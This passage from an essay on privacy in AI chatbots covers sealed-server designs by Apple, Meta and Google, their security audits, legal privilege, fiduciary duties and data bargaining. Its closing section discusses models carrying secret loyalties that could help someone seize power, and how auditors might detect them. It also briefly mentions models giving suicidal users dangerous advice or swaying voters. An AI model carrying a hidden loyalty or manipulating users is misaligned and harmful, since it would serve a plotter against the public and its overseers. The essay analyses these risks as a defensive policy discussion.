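where r′ is the random number in the report and L is a public list of approved software. Checking r prevents the server from reusing an old report. Cloudflare, another outside company, keeps the list for Meta, so Meta can't secretly run a version that isn't on it. Apple's list has a mathematical structure that exposes any removal, while Meta's is a simple log that depends on Cloudflare's honesty.

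Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to study the program to determine whether it is safe. Apple promises to publish every version for inspection within 90 days of adding it to the list, and it pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. A harmful version could therefore run for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private.

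The server deletes each request after answering it. Apple's servers also generate new random encryption keys for their disks at every restart, which makes any data left on the disks unreadable. Meta's servers don't store messages, so the phone has to resend the earlier part of a conversation with each new question. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's critique of Apple's design, points out that a server can run a model without retaining user data but can't train one on that data without retaining some of it in the model's weights.

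Many people want to keep their conversations, which requires an archive somewhere. The chatbot Confer encrypts them with a key that the user's device creates and stores, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. Confer therefore can't read the archive, however long the user lets it grow.

### What the security reviews found

Meta hired two security companies to examine Private Processing in the first half of 2025. Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or kept it afterwards (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). But it listed 28 problems, eight of them severe. Meta fully fixed six of the eight and partly fixed the other two. NCC Group listed 21 problems, of which Meta fixed 16 (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security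 and Privacy Assessment*). One of these would have let an attacker keep using an old version of the software with known weaknesses. Another could have let Meta supply false encryption keys and single out particular users.

Some of the remaining risks can't be fixed by correcting code. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that users must trust Meta not to hide anything harmful in software that isn't public, to guard its signing keys and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. They also say the hardware has "imperfect track records". Hess and colleagues warn that AMD's protections don't cover advanced physical attacks, such as tampering with a server's memory while it runs. Neither hackers nor most employees could easily do this, but Meta has physical access to the servers because it owns the buildings. Meta's list of threats excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers, and a government might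 be able to force such collusion.

An attacker may be able to read WhatsApp messages without breaking into the server. The app displays messages on the phone in readable form, so a malicious update could copy them before the phone encrypts anything. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that checking what the app does would take significant work.

Private Processing is also designed to let some data leave the sealed server unencrypted. If a question needs current information, the model can send up to five web searches of up to 100 characters each. Meta doesn't attach the user's name to these searches and lets users turn them off, but the searches can still reveal details such as an illness, an employer and a town.

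NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay in Google's system could unmask users under certain conditions, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group (2025) also said that it had only partially reviewed a few components.

In June 2026 Apple began to extend its system to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for the most sensitive components, attestation now relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one is not enough. Apple also said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

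Smaller services can be much weaker than their advertising suggests. *Is private inference real yet?* grades several of them and gives some its lowest grade, in one case because outsiders could not verify which code was running. Users of a sealed server that nobody can check must rely almost entirely on the operator's promise not to read their data.

Low adoption may be a bigger problem than any of these flaws. The five large chatbots that Christakis compared train on consumers' conversations by default, so their owners can read them. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* describes an exception, and Anthropic has described its own work on sealed processing. But a company can't use conversations it can't read for advertising or training, so it has a financial reason to seal only some of them.

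### The conflict with public safety

Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, reports that Confer's data is meant to be unreadable to hackers and law enforcement. A warrant served on the company would be useless. The company would also find it harder to discover that criminals were using its model to write malware, or that the model was giving suicidal people dangerous advice. If ChatGPT had worked this way, OpenAI's staff could not have seen or reported the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages. Research such as Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations would need users to volunteer their conversations.

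Supporters of private AI computation can answer that the police keep their other methods, such as searching a suspect's phone with a warrant, sending in an undercover officer or talking to the person who received a threat. These methods take effort for each suspect, so they are hard to use against a whole population. But they work badly when nobody complains, as with much child abuse material.

A sealed server can still refuse requests. Meta's system can include models that classify what users send, and Meta designed it so that the company can't learn the results, even from the amount of traffic between servers. The system could therefore refuse to help someone build a bomb without revealing that person's identity to anyone.

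A company could also let the server report a few very serious kinds of request. This might have saved lives in some cases, but a government could then demand that the server also report people who draft strike leaflets. Attestation would show researchers a new fingerprint, so they would know that something had changed. But if the company kept its models and instructions private, as Meta does, they could not tell which requests the server now reported. Publishing the instructions would solve this, but it would also help criminals avoid being reported.

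The right balance between privacy and police access probably depends on the service. Summarising WhatsApp messages on a sealed server takes very little access away from the police, because the messages were already end-to-end encrypted. Moving a general chatbot to one takes away access that they have now. The loss would be most serious for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a company could reasonably leave such abilities out of its sealed service.

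### Privilege for AI conversations

The essay on the OECD's website also suggests that policymakers explore giving AI conversations the kind of privilege that protects talks with a lawyer, so that people who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist can speak frankly to a chatbot. US courts don't recognise a general privilege of this kind, and Heppner's claim failed partly because Claude is not a lawyer.

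Chatbots, unlike lawyers, have no professional duties and can't lose the right to practise. A general privilege for chatbot conversations would also hide evidence from people with good reasons to want it, such as the victims of a fraud planned with a chatbot. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for advice sought to commit a crime, and an AI privilege would need one too. The privilege would also have to belong to the user, because otherwise a company could invoke it to conceal its chatbot's bad advice.

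Privilege would be most useful against prosecutors and opponents in lawsuits, who need evidence that a court will accept. It would hardly hinder a blackmailer like Montesinos, who never intended to go to court.

### Duties and bans on using personal data

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating online companies as *information fiduciaries*. Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, must act in the interest of the people who rely on them. Companies that hold personal data would owe their users similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. For example, a chatbot company could not use a user's worries about debt to steer them towards an expensive loan.

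Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with users' whenever the business depends on advertising based on personal data. Unlike most doctors, a social network earns more by keeping people talking. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from reducing their size or changing their business model.

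Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would take priority. This resolves the formal conflict, but a company would still have a strong incentive to interpret the duty narrowly. The proposal therefore suits a chatbot funded by subscriptions better than one funded by advertising. Senator Brian Schatz has repeatedly introduced the Data Care Act, which would impose such duties, but Congress has not passed it.

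The EU AI Act already forbids some uses. Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, when the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context. For example, a city could not refuse someone housing because their chatbot conversations about politics gave them a low score. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

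The condition of significant harm leaves a large gap. If a chatbot moved millions of voters by two points each, a regulator would struggle to show that it had seriously harmed any of them. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a government would probably claim such a purpose for mass surveillance. Sealed servers could also make manipulation harder to prove, since neither the company nor the regulator could look at past conversations. WhatsApp users could supply the evidence themselves by switching on and exporting reports of what Private Processing received and returned.

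### Bargaining over data as a group

One user who threatens to leave a chatbot company has almost no bargaining power, because one person's data are worth so little to the company. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that large groups of people appoint trusted organisations to negotiate for them. The proposal covers journalism and research as well as records of chatbot use. Besides payment, the organisations could demand that companies limit how they use the data and report what they do with them.

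If enough people sell their data only on joint terms, competition authorities may treat them as a cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to clarify or expand exemptions from antitrust law. They doubt ordinary regulation would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and work across borders. They don't expect openly available models to solve the problem either, since the best models may remain closed and even open ones take money to run.

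Their main concern is giving people who produce information a reason to keep producing it, which is different from keeping secrets safe. An organisation that negotiated a good price might encourage its members to hand over more data. If it collected their conversations to sell access, it would become an archive holder too. A strike would affect only future data, and the company would keep what it already had.

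### Checking who the AI obeys

Private messages are less dangerous if the AI that reads them won't help someone plotting to seize power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors look for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that trained it, since testing a finished model from outside can miss them. They also want AI systems that do research to refuse to build such loyalties into their successors. This would partly replace the safeguard that human engineers provide today, when they can refuse to do such work. The company's security measures would also have to apply to its senior executives, who are most able to order an exception.

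Davidson and colleagues also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several providers. Suppose that each of two models has a 10% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter and that these chances are independent. Both are then compromised with a probability of 1%. Now suppose that both run on the same company's cloud, and that there is also a 5% chance that someone there tampers with both. The probability becomes

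0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) warns that models that look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud, chip supplier or distribution platform. Apple, for example, built its latest models with the technologies behind Google's Gemini, and some of them run in Google's data centres on NVIDIA chips. A government that bought one system from Apple and another from Google would have less variety than it seemed to have.

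A leader on the way to seizing power could abolish many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but they think some are hard for one person to remove, such as oversight by the legislature or contract terms that the software enforces. They also think leaders may never consider a coup if no clear opportunity arises.

Abuse can be corrected only if someone notices it in time. The essay on the OECD's website proposes that companies publish how often their own staff open conversations, in addition to the number of outside requests. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on government requests, but those wouldn't include searches by an engineer like Alzabarah or by a chief executive looking for a senator's messages. A company could leave such searches out of its own count, so an outside auditor would need direct access to the records of who opened which conversations.
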